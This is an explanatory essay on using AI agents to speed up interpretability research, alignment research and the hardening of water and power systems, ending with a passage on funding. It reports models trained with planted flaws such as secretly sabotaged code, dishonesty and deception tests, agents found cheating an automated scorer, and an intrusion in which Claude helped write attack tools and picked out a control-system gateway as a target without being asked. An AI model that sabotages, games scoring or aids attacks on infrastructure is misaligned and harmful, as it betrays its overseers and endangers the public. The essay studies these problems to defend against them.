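Interpretability researchers can run their experiments on a computer, without patients, factories or test buildings. They can record every number a model computes and repeat an experiment as often as they like. But they can't understand the model from these numbers alone. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes the list through many layers that each change it a little. The model learned the rules for these changes in training, and no programmer wrote them down.

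If developers knew which internal process produces a behavior, they could better predict what the model will do in untested situations and perhaps change the behavior.

### From a behavior to an explanation

Researchers pick a behavior, find internal features linked to it, describe them, change them, and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. Anthropic's interpretability team did this with Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). In one example, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, although neither the sentence nor the answer mentions a spider. Claude might identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has, or it might simply have learned to associate webs with the number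 8.

A feature is a pattern in the activation that stands for some concept. Gurnee and colleagues look for features with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which finds the patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they compute one matrix:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, at the same place in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change at layer ℓ moves the last layer. Averaging over 1,000 passages removes effects that are peculiar to one passage. Every language model already has a matrix W that converts its last activation into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens combines the two:

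word scores = W × J × h(ℓ)

The words with the highest scores describe the activation. "Spider" appears among them partway through the layers. Other methods find patterns with no word attached, so someone has to read the passages where a pattern is strongest and work out what they have in common.

To test the description, the team measured the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activation and swapped them, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed to 6, as expected if Claude looks up the number of legs for whichever animal the pattern encodes. The team also swapped the "France" pattern for the "China" pattern in four prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, so all four computations seem to use the same pattern.

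### Steps that machines already do

Software has always done the calculations for finding and editing patterns inside models, but describing the patterns used to take human judgment. AI took over part of that step early. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons (the smallest computing units) in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then predicted, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages. Each explanation's score, at most 1, measured how closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual responses. Only about 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

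The result was poor partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have since turned to sparse dictionary learning, which breaks each activation into a few patterns drawn from a very large collection. These patterns are easier to describe, and language models now write many of the descriptions. But Gurnee and colleagues note that training a dictionary is expensive.

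Agents can also carry out whole investigations. In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. The agent could question the model, search its training data and inspect its features. A single investigation found the flaw 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent the Jacobian lens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. He judged that the lens did moderately better than dictionary features in this test and needed far fewer resources to build, though it did worse on some problems. He expects it to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

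### The human work behind one finding

Gurnee and colleagues found that only a few dozen of Claude's word-linked patterns are active at any moment, and that these account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. They compare the patterns to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, a small shared channel that many specialized systems can read.

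The comparison led to a new training method. The team interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. On a test of whether the model admits to faking a result, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the training included no answers of the kind the test asks for. Removing the word patterns that the training had strengthened, such as "honestly" and "truth", raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, of deception, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the patterns raised it only to 0.23, so they explain only part of that improvement.

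The paper has sixteen authors. Two of them, Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey, conceived the lens, and others wrote the code, trained dictionaries for comparison and built tools for browsing the results. Another 23 researchers commented on drafts, including Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey in May and June 2026 and say that the team's report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions.

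Agents could have done some of this work. When Nanda's group gave the paper to a coding agent, it rebuilt the lens for another model fairly well, though Nanda recommends checking such copies carefully. But an agent working from a finished paper doesn't have to come up with the hypothesis that the words a model could say might mark out a special set of patterns, or design experiments that could disprove it. Nobody has measured how often agents can do those steps on their own.

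### Why more labor should help

Dictionary methods find millions of features in a single large model. At ten minutes per feature, a person would need more than 800 working years to examine ten million of them. Many agents could work in parallel, because describing one feature rarely depends on describing another, and nobody has to prepare samples or recruit volunteers. By the first and third of the four questions for judging a program, interpretability looks like one of the most labor-limited programs on the list.

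In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the same shortage in the neighboring field of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They write that human researchers are the bottleneck, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built agents to work on one well-defined problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

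Unlike that problem, interpretability mostly lacks a score, which makes it much harder to answer yes to the second question, whether results can be checked easily.

### No answer key

Interpretability has no check as conclusive as a reproducible crash in security research or a proof checker in mathematics. Nobody has a list of what a model's features mean, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests. For example, the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons could score well by fitting the test passages and still be wrong about other text.

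Changing a feature is a stronger test, but even when the change has the predicted effect, the result can have several explanations. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and swapping its internal "France" feature for "China" changes the answer from Paris to Beijing. This suggests that the model first identifies the country and then looks up its capital. But the features for France and Paris might share a general "French" component, in which case the swap could change the answer directly even if the model never took the intermediate step.

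Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answer as well as the country. In the middle layers, swapping the country worked much better, which persuaded Nanda that the intermediate step is real. When his group tried similar questions on another model, swapping the country also worked, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. He suspects those questions were too easy. An agent that had swapped only the country would have reported success for both models.

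Researchers can test a tool against a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether the tool finds it. Anthropic trained one model to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which it doesn't show for an unmodified model. This is good evidence that the lens can pick up some planted flaws. But Nanda warns that such training tends to fill a model's activations with the planted subject, which makes a planted flaw easier to find than one that arose on its own.

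Comparing two tools helps only if they make different mistakes. In the test of the auditing agent with the lens, the reference answers came partly from another interpretability tool that describes activations in full sentences. Nanda isn't confident those answers were right, and he notes that the researchers share this concern.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that automation could make this problem worse. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the result implies about a model's safety is fuzzy, and people's judgment of such questions is often systematically wrong. Training agents to win human approval then removes the mistakes that reviewers notice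 and leaves the ones they miss.

Because copies of one model often share mistakes, a thousand agent-written studies might provide much less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose three checks each miss a fault 10% of the time. All three will miss it once in a thousand cases if the checks are independent, but they can all miss it as often as once in ten if they share a blind spot. In physics, later experiments usually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in alignment the error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous model.

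Their argument is about safety assessments as a whole. It is weaker for a claim about one feature, which other researchers can retest with a new swap, and stronger for a conclusion, drawn from many such claims, that a model is safe. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with their lens would be enough to show that a model is safe. The lens can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some of its word lists, and they haven't measured how often this happens. Well-practiced computations may also leave no trace in the word patterns.

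### Computing power and open-weight models

Computing power limits some methods much more than others. A dictionary takes a long training run, while the lens needs only one matrix for each layer. Nanda notes that ten passages worked almost as well as 1,000 in the team's own tests. His group built a version for an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using eight high-end GPUs and four passages. Research organizations outside the AI companies could afford that.

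Outsiders can't study the internals of Claude or of OpenAI's and Google's leading models, because the companies don't publish the trained parameters. They can send these models questions and read the answers. With an open-weight model, they can also record and edit activations, retrain the model, and publish everything others need to repeat the work. Anthropic released its code for the lens and helped set up a public demonstration on open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them.

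Results from open-weight models may not hold for the most capable systems. Nanda's group repeated several of the Claude experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The experiments on translation and typo correction worked, but those on rhyme and mental arithmetic failed. The groups of layers that do different jobs were also less distinct than in Claude. Nanda can't say whether the failures come from mistakes in his group's experiments or from Qwen's weaker abilities. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large commercial models and don't know whether smaller ones have the same structure in reduced form or lack it.

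The lens also displayed something in Qwen, the open model, that it had not found in Claude. When Qwen read an ambiguous line, such as the opening of what might be a poem, the lens displayed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". A single Chinese vocabulary entry can hold a whole question, so the lens could display a concept that would take several English words. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar patterns that the lens can't display, but the result is preliminary.

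Open-weight models are better for developing methods than for learning about frontier models, which only their developers can inspect or let others inspect. Outside researchers could have agents try thousands of ideas on open models, but someone with access to frontier models would have to check whether the best ideas still work on them.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far agents can get on safety problems that do have a score. They chose ten well-known failures of language models, including flattering users instead of telling them the truth, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure they picked a small open-weight model, three to five public tests for the agents to try to improve on, and one test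 that the agents never saw.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a common forum. For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

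share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes half the gap on one test and none on another gets zero instead of the 25% an ordinary average would give it. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities and excluded the 2.4% of methods in which they found cheating.

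The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The models also improved in almost every case when tested in conversations with an automated auditor, which tries to provoke the bad behavior over several turns.

Twenty-eight researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers cost $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost at most $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting GPUs.

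Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and better resources, might have proposed better ideas. The result is still useful evidence for the more modest claim that agents can cheaply supply many promising methods and people can then refine the best ones.

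In a further test, the agents did no better when they started from one of the human ideas than when they chose their own direction. This suggests that they didn't need help choosing where to begin, at least on problems that earlier papers had covered well. For flattery, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach.

The experiment shows little about whether agents can do interpretability research. The agents changed how a model behaves but never had to explain why it behaved that way. On disguised harmful requests, their methods edited an internal pattern linked to refusing, but earlier researchers had already found that pattern. The agents could only work on failures that someone had already turned into a test. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare to measure. They also didn't check whether the improvements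 survive long training on other tasks.

### Which research speeds up first

If AI speeds up capability research before interpretability research, interpretability could fall further behind even while it accelerates. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Jan Wehner argues that this is likely. He compares five areas of safety research with five of capability research, rates each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make a tenfold speed-up easier, and combines the ratings in a weighted average. The table shows three of the ten areas and leaves out the two factors with the lowest weights.

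| Factor (weight) | Interpretability | Better pre-training methods | Cheaper training and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback (2.5) | 3.88 | 7.50 | 9.12 |
| Limited by labor more than by computing (2.5) | 7.88 | 2.12 | 5.25 |
| Engineering more than insight (1.5) | 4.56 | 6.12 | 6.23 |
| Short tasks (1.0) | 7.62 | 3.12 | 6.12 |
| Companies' incentive to automate (0.5) | 3.88 | 9.38 | 9.12 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 5.53 | 5.37 | 7.09 |

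Capability research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Interpretability scores slightly higher than pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, because pre-training experiments need so much computing power. Interpretability scores lower than all the capability areas except pre-training, mainly because its results are hard to check.

Wehner spent about a week on his estimates and calls them very uncertain. They average his own judgments with those of three AI models, and changing the weights can change the ranking. He didn't consider how well work in each area can be split among many agents, a factor that would probably favor interpretability. Little data exists to replace his guesses. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, but they note that nobody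 knows whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do. They recommend that companies track the two separately.

The best reply in the comments on Wehner's post is that capability research will lose much of its clear feedback. Today researchers can test a new model on tasks that take minutes or hours. Once models succeed at most tasks that take a week, finding out whether a new one is better will take weeks, unless researchers find a quicker substitute. Safety researchers already rely on substitutes, many of which need only short experiments. The commenter grants that this doesn't apply to making models cheaper without changing their ability, or to pre-training, which has a good quick measure.

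The reply narrows Wehner's gap but doesn't close it. Short experiments help interpretability only if someone can interpret the results. Chen and colleagues also expect the harder alignment failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, so safety tests would slow down too. Another commenter doubts that capability research is mostly engineering, since the largest advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, came from unusual insight. If so, automating capability research would also be slower, but explanations would be no easier to check.

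Wehner recommends turning more safety problems into work with a measurable score. If interpretability had a feedback rating of 7.5, the same as pre-training, its average in his ratings would rise from 5.53 to about 6.6, just above the average for capability research. One way to improve the feedback would be to build a large public collection of open-weight models with many different planted flaws and known internal mechanisms. Agents could practice on some of these models, and researchers could hold back the rest to test whether the agents' explanations were right.

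## Making power, water and industrial systems harder to disrupt

Engineers can't copy a water plant or power grid and take it apart repeatedly, as interpretability researchers can with an open-weight model, because the plant or grid has to keep running while they improve it. They aim for resilience, the ability to keep an essential service going when something breaks or someone attacks it. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe resilient systems as ones that anticipate disruption, keep critical functions running, recover efficiently and keep learning. Operators therefore need to prevent failures, limit how far they spread and restore service quickly.

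In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran broke into the controller of a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. According to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, the controller was on the internet and still had its factory password, so a new password would probably have prevented the break-in. The Government Accountability Office says in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) that workers halted pumping at the station and ran the system by hand, so service depended on people who still knew how to do that.

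### Equipment that stays in service for decades

The device in Aliquippa was a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that runs machinery. Many times a second, it reads sensors and runs a short program that determines whether equipment should be on or off. At a pumping station, it might start a pump when the water in a tank falls below three meters and stop it at five. Operators supervise many controllers from one screen, often remotely. On the power grid, similar devices called relays measure the current in each line and disconnect a line that carries too much. Many are in substations, next to the transformers that raise or lower the voltage.

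Owners keep this equipment for decades because it still works and replacing it interrupts a service. GAO reports that many water systems date from before today's cyber threats, and that their aging control equipment often can't work with modern security software. Upgrades may cost more than a small utility can afford, since the same money also has to cover compliance with clean water rules. In the power grid, more than half of the small distribution transformers in the United States, about 40 million units, have passed their expected service life, according to a Wood Mackenzie analysis cited in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

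Large power transformers are the hardest items to replace. The largest weigh about 400 tons, and manufacturers make about 1.3 units of each design, according to slides by ARPA-E (2026), the US Energy Department's advanced research agency. One company's spare therefore rarely fits another's substation.

Delivery of power transformers has also become much slower. Buyers waited months in 2020 but two to four years by June 2024, and one US factory quoted five, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) describes an International Energy Agency (IEA) survey of leading companies worldwide, which found waits of up to four years for large transformers and average waits almost double those of 2021. In May 2026, pv magazine's *U.S. transformer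 market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) still gave four years as the upper end for high-capacity units and reported that some buyers were refurbishing old ones in the meantime.

Some equipment brokers told POWER magazine that there is no real equipment shortage and that buyers look in too few places. If they are right, agents could help by searching more suppliers and comparing specifications. But manufacturers also depend on scarce materials. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

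### From an inventory to a spare part

The table follows a project to make a pumping station more resilient. Most power and factory projects go through similar steps.

| Step | Work at the station | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| List the equipment | Open cabinets, record models and software versions, trace cables | Skilled field labor |
| Analyze software and design | Look for flaws, unsafe settings and single points of failure | Research labor |
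| Simulate failures | Work out what else stops if a pump, power line or controller fails | Research labor |
| Choose changes | Compare cost and protection, then get the owner's approval | Research labor and permission |
| Schedule an outage | Find hours when the town can do without the station | Permission |
| Install | Fit new controllers, switches or valves | Equipment and skilled field labor |
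| Test | Run pumps through normal and emergency conditions | Skilled field labor |
| Train staff | Practice with the new equipment and by hand | Skilled field labor |
| Hold spares | Buy and store replacements | Equipment |

Automated research mainly speeds up the work in the second, third and fourth rows. How much this shortens the whole project depends on what the owner has to buy. Suppose a utility needs 16 weeks to study and design the replacement of a large transformer, 128 weeks to get it (the US average in POWER's figures for mid-2025) and 8 weeks to install and test it. Making the study and design work instant would cut the project from 152 weeks to 136, a speed-up of 1.12 times. Keeping that work at 16 weeks but returning to the 50-week delivery typical of 2021 would cut the project to 74 weeks. A project that only changes settings and network connections has no delivery time, so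 faster analysis helps it much more.

Field workers are also in short supply. About 8 million people build, maintain and operate the world's grids, and the IEA estimates that this workforce has to grow by 1.5 million by 2030 under current policies.

Research can sometimes make equipment less of a bottleneck. ARPA-E's slides list flexible transformers, which could fit more than one site, among the technologies that might ease the shortage. Suppose 50 utilities each depend on one large transformer, each transformer has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a replacement takes three years. The utilities can expect an average of 1.5 failures during a three-year wait. If every transformer has a different design, they need 50 spares to be fully protected. If one design fits everywhere, four shared spares would be enough about 98% of the time. A storm or an attack could destroy several transformers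 at once, so a real reserve should be larger. Agents could explore thousands of designs on a computer, but somebody still has to build prototypes and test them at full voltage.

### Reading firmware without its source code

Firmware is the software stored inside a device such as a controller. Its manufacturer usually keeps the source code private, so an analyst starts with the machine code, copied from an update file or a memory chip. The analyst works out which processor it runs on and uses software to turn it back into something like source code. The result lacks the original names and comments, so a function that checks a password may appear only as "function 1142". The analyst then works out what each function does, traces data from the network to the places where a mistake could be exploited, and tries the suspected attack on a real device or a simulation of one.

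This takes a lot of specialized labor, much of it well suited to agents because a successful attack on a test device makes a result easy to check, and analysts can examine different functions in parallel. The result also applies to every copy of the device, so one analysis can help all of its owners. After Aliquippa, federal agencies counted at least 75 compromised controllers of the same make, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems (Hammer).

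The strongest results in automated flaw-finding come mostly from programs whose source code the agents could read, so agents may do worse on firmware. They can also find flaws in old controllers that nobody is left to fix. For those controllers, a list of dangerous network messages may be more useful, because a utility can block the messages without touching the device.

Attackers can save labor in the same way. In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens controllers, particularly to write attack scripts and disguise them as monitoring tools, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*.

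WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that the security company Dragos studied. The intruder used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to write and refine tools, including a 17,000-line program for stealing passwords and moving through the office network. Claude identified a gateway to the plant's control systems as a likely critical target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder had compromised the control systems. The models sped up known methods but produced no new ones for attacking industrial equipment.

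### Simulating failures that spread

When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines almost at once. Suppose three identical lines bring 240 megawatts to a city. Each carries 80 and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 each, their relays disconnect them, and the city loses power. If the lines were bringing in only 200 megawatts, the city would keep its power, because the two remaining lines would carry 100 each.

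Grid planners check that the system survives the loss of any single component. For a grid with 10,000 lines, this takes 10,000 simulations, and checking every pair of lines takes about 50 million. At one second each, checking the pairs would take one computer 19 months, or a thousand computers 14 hours. This amount of computing is manageable. Engineers spend their time updating the model to match the actual grid, deciding which combinations of failures and weather are plausible, working out why a simulation produces an absurd result and choosing a remedy.

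Agents could do much of this work. They can test a model by replaying a recorded disturbance and comparing the result with what happened. This test may miss a relay setting that matters in a rare chain of failures but that no earlier event has revealed. Utilities also restrict access to detailed grid models because the models would help an attacker, so outside researchers need permission to start.

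Planners run similar simulations when a power plant, battery or data center asks to connect to the grid. If one applicant drops out, the results for others may change, and planners then have to rerun the simulations. Faster studies could shorten the queue, which holds more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide, according to IEA figures in Construction Digital's *IEA*. A shorter queue improves resilience when the new connections add backup power. A data center mostly adds demand, and a hurried study of one could leave the grid weaker.

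Studies can also show how to carry more power on existing lines. Wind cools a power line, for example, so a line with sensors can safely exceed its fixed limit on a windy day. The IEA estimates that such technologies could make room for 450 to 700 gigawatts of advanced projects, other things being equal. They need little new equipment, which makes them a good use of cheap engineering labor. That labor would help less with new lines, because permits remain the main cause of delay in transmission projects.

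### Recovery plans for thousands of utilities

The United States has over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. About 50,000 of the drinking water systems are community water systems, which serve people where they live, and most of those are small. Few can write a good recovery plan by themselves. Such a plan covers who opens which valve by hand and in what order, where the staff keep copies of the controllers' programs, how long the water in the tanks will last, and whom to call.

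If a specialist needs two weeks per plan, plans for 50,000 systems take about 2,000 person-years. If agents draft each plan from pump manuals, maps and earlier plans, and a specialist spends one day checking it with the operator, the total falls to about 200 person-years. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the work is limited by labor. The one-day check is hard to eliminate because an agent won't know, for example, that a valve has rusted shut. Operators would still need to run a drill to find out whether a plan works.

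The water plant in Concord, New Hampshire, runs with less than half the staff it would need without remote and automated control, its superintendent told New Hampshire Bulletin (*Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers*, 2026). If an attack disables that control, the plant needs more than twice as many people at short notice. A good plan for such an attack would name the extra people, perhaps retired operators or staff from a neighboring town.

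Training helps operators notice gaps in their utility's preparations. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports that more than 90% of the 57 people who answered a survey after a training program understood the basics of cybersecurity better, and several discovered that their utility had no plan for maintaining service in an emergency. The results leave out participants who didn't complete the survey, and they measure intentions more than changes at the plant.

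### A small utility with an orphaned controller

An article in Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a water utility with a controller certified in 2011. According to the article, there is often no source code for such a device and no supplier left to ask. Suppose this controller runs the pumps and chlorine dosing for a town of 3,000 people, and the operator can adjust it from home. The utility could replace it, isolate it from outside networks or protect the software already running on it.

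| Option | What it protects against | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the controller | Known flaws in the old device, lack of support | Mistakes in the new program, weak passwords | Equipment, installation, an outage |
| Isolate it | Attacks over the internet | Infected laptops, someone inside the plant | Staff time on site |
| Harden the running binary | Attacks that depend on a particular memory layout | Stolen passwords, harmful but valid commands | Specialist work, testing, possible approval |

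To replace the controller, an engineer first has to work out what the old one does. If the utility has a copy of the control program, an agent could explain it, rewrite it for a new model and compare the two versions on years of recorded sensor readings. The recordings may not include dangerous events, such as a chlorine sensor getting stuck, so the engineer has to create test cases for them. Then the utility has to pay for the device, shut down the pumps and test the new system with real water. Cheap research shortens the engineering work before installation and lowers the engineering bill.

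Isolating the controller is quicker. The strictest way is to unplug its connection, so that an operator has to drive to the plant to change a setting. A town that used remote control to save on staff then loses some of that saving. Less strict options are to send readings out but accept no commands, or to allow remote logins only through a separate, well-protected gateway. Either would have stopped attacks like the one in Aliquippa. Someone has to keep checking the connection, because a contractor may reconnect the controller to save a trip.

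The Infosecurity Magazine article favors the third option for equipment that can't be patched in time. Many attacks on memory errors work only if the attacker knows where things are in memory. Software can rearrange the compiled program, or binary, to change those locations. The flaw remains, but the attacker can no longer exploit it as planned. This doesn't require source code, and agents that can read firmware might make it affordable for rare devices.

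The article also claims that the device needs no new certification because only the compiled program changes, but it offers no evidence, and the certifier may well treat a changed binary as a changed device. The modified program also has to fit in a small memory and run fast enough to control the pumps. A failed attack may still crash the controller, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the water. Rearranging memory does not stop an intruder who logs in with the factory password and raises the chlorine dose.

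For this utility, isolation should come first, because it is the cheapest option and stops the kind of attack that small systems have suffered. The utility could also buy a used controller of the same model as a spare and to test changes before they reach the pumps. Replacement can wait for the budget and a planned outage, and hardening makes sense mainly if the controller has to stay online until it is replaced. The article puts an inventory before all of these steps, because a utility can't protect a device it doesn't know it has.

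### Whether cheap research reaches small operators

Attacks on water systems have become more common. By July 30, 2026, the FBI had reports of attacks from 27 water providers in at least seven states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* (2026). The New Hampshire Bulletin later reported attacks in at least 12 states that month.

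Skeptics doubt that better research would have made much difference. Weak passwords and open remote logins, which explain the best-known incidents, can be fixed without research. Hammer cites Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures from May 2024 showing that over 70% of the water systems the agency had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, told SC Media that federal warnings all give the same good advice, but that a utility with one person handling everything from email to controllers can't act on it. He wants direct funding, shared detection tools and regional cooperation. His company works in the same market, but other evidence supports his description of staffing. In MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), an official of a cybersecurity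 professionals' association said that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees who share several jobs and rely heavily on contractors. GAO reports a workforce shortage but not how many utilities have no security staff.

Nobody can easily force operators to act either. In March 2023 the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of drinking water systems, but it withdrew the requirement seven months later after legal challenges (GAO). GAO's David Hinchman says in Federal News Network's *Our drinking water systems are more connected than ever* (2026) that the agency mostly has to persuade operators, and that some measures never happen because it can't require them.

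The more hopeful view is that outsiders can do the work for utilities. Project Watershed 250, a pilot that the White House and Texas launched on August 31, 2026, offers assessments and hands-on repair help (Texas Cyber Command, *Texas to Lead Project Watershed 250 Cybersecurity Pilot*, 2026). It is also testing AI tools from Microsoft, Reflection AI and other companies at no charge to utilities (SC Media, *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas*). Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the announcement didn't include the number that would join (MeriTalk, *White House Launches Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants to expand whatever works to other states and sectors.

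The hopeful view is plausible where the adviser already visits the plant. A contractor with good agents could analyze the controllers of fifty towns in the time one town used to take, and draft the changes for each, but somebody still has to make those changes. In 2025 the EPA found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked on individual fixes, according to Water Online's *EPA Actions Help Safeguard Water Systems From Cyberattacks* (2026). At that pace, reaching all 50,000 community systems would take about 180 years. If agents did three quarters of the work for each system, it would still take 45 years, so most utilities will also need help from states, contractors and neighbors. The Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force (2025) recommends starting with a short list of basic practices that every utility can manage. Some basic steps, such as changing a factory password, take a few minutes.

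## Who would pay for the research

Small utilities often can't afford security specialists, but protective research is underfunded even when the people it protects are rich. Whoever pays for it usually receives only a small part of the benefit.

### Why protection attracts too little money

Suppose a million companies use the same free software library. An audit would cost $100,000 and save each company $1 on average. Together they would save $1 million, ten times the cost. But no company would spend $100,000 to save $1, and each can hope that another one pays, because everybody can use the fixes once the maintainers publish them.

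Economists call such a thing a public good. One person's use leaves no less for others, and the supplier can't easily exclude people who haven't paid. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should buy. It should keep buying until

benefit to person 1 + benefit to person 2 + … + benefit to person n = cost of one more unit

A private buyer counts only one of the terms on the left and so stops much earlier.

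The harm is also rare, and much of it falls on other people. If a town's water utility has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost $5 million in total, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. Protection that costs $20,000 a year and prevents most attacks is therefore worthwhile for the town. But if the utility itself would pay only $500,000 of the damage, its own expected loss is $5,000 a year, and the same protection looks like a waste of money. A manager who stays for four years has a 96% chance of never seeing an attack, even without protection.

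For the same reason, success is hard to see. If nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the protection worked or the town was lucky, so the protection is an easy target for budget cuts. Wastewater monitoring costs less than a dollar a year per person covered. Based on its estimated benefits in a pandemic like COVID-19, it would be worth about $15 a year per person even if such a pandemic came only once a century. The Trump administration nevertheless proposed cutting most of its budget.

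Some protection is a private good. For example, a bank that hardens its own payment system keeps most of the benefit, so it needs no subsidy.

### What the bill consists of when research is cheap

Cheap research can make it worthwhile for a single user to fund a public good. If agents cut the cost of the library audit from $100,000 to $1,000, a bank that expects to save $5,000 will pay for it alone, and the other users will benefit for free. Nobody has to organize a million companies to share the cost. This works only where at least one user has enough at stake and research is most of the cost.

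In the earlier example of recovery plans for small water systems, agents cut the specialists' work on 50,000 plans from about 2,000 person-years to about 200. At $150,000 per person-year, the cost of that work falls from $300 million to $30 million. If running the agents costs $100 per plan, it adds $5 million, and expert review makes up 86% of the total. Halving the price of the models would then save $2.5 million, while halving the time for review would save $15 million.

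The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford's AI Index, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test went from $20 per million tokens (pieces of text) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

But total bills can rise while unit prices fall, because people give the strongest models longer tasks. Moving Bun to Rust, for example, used about $165,000 of model time. A bigger bill can still be good value. In the Vero tests, GPT-5.5 cost about three times as much in total at extra-high effort as at medium effort, but solved more than ten times as many projects.

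A laboratory that sorts unusual genetic sequences from sewage can wait for today's AI capabilities to become cheaper, because its task stays roughly the same. Software defenders are less able to wait, since attackers can also buy better models each year. They need something close to the best model available, and they may need the developer's permission to use its most capable version for security work.

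### Cash, credits and products

Several companies and foundations have announced money for software security since the spring of 2026. The headline amounts differ 500-fold and refer to very different things.

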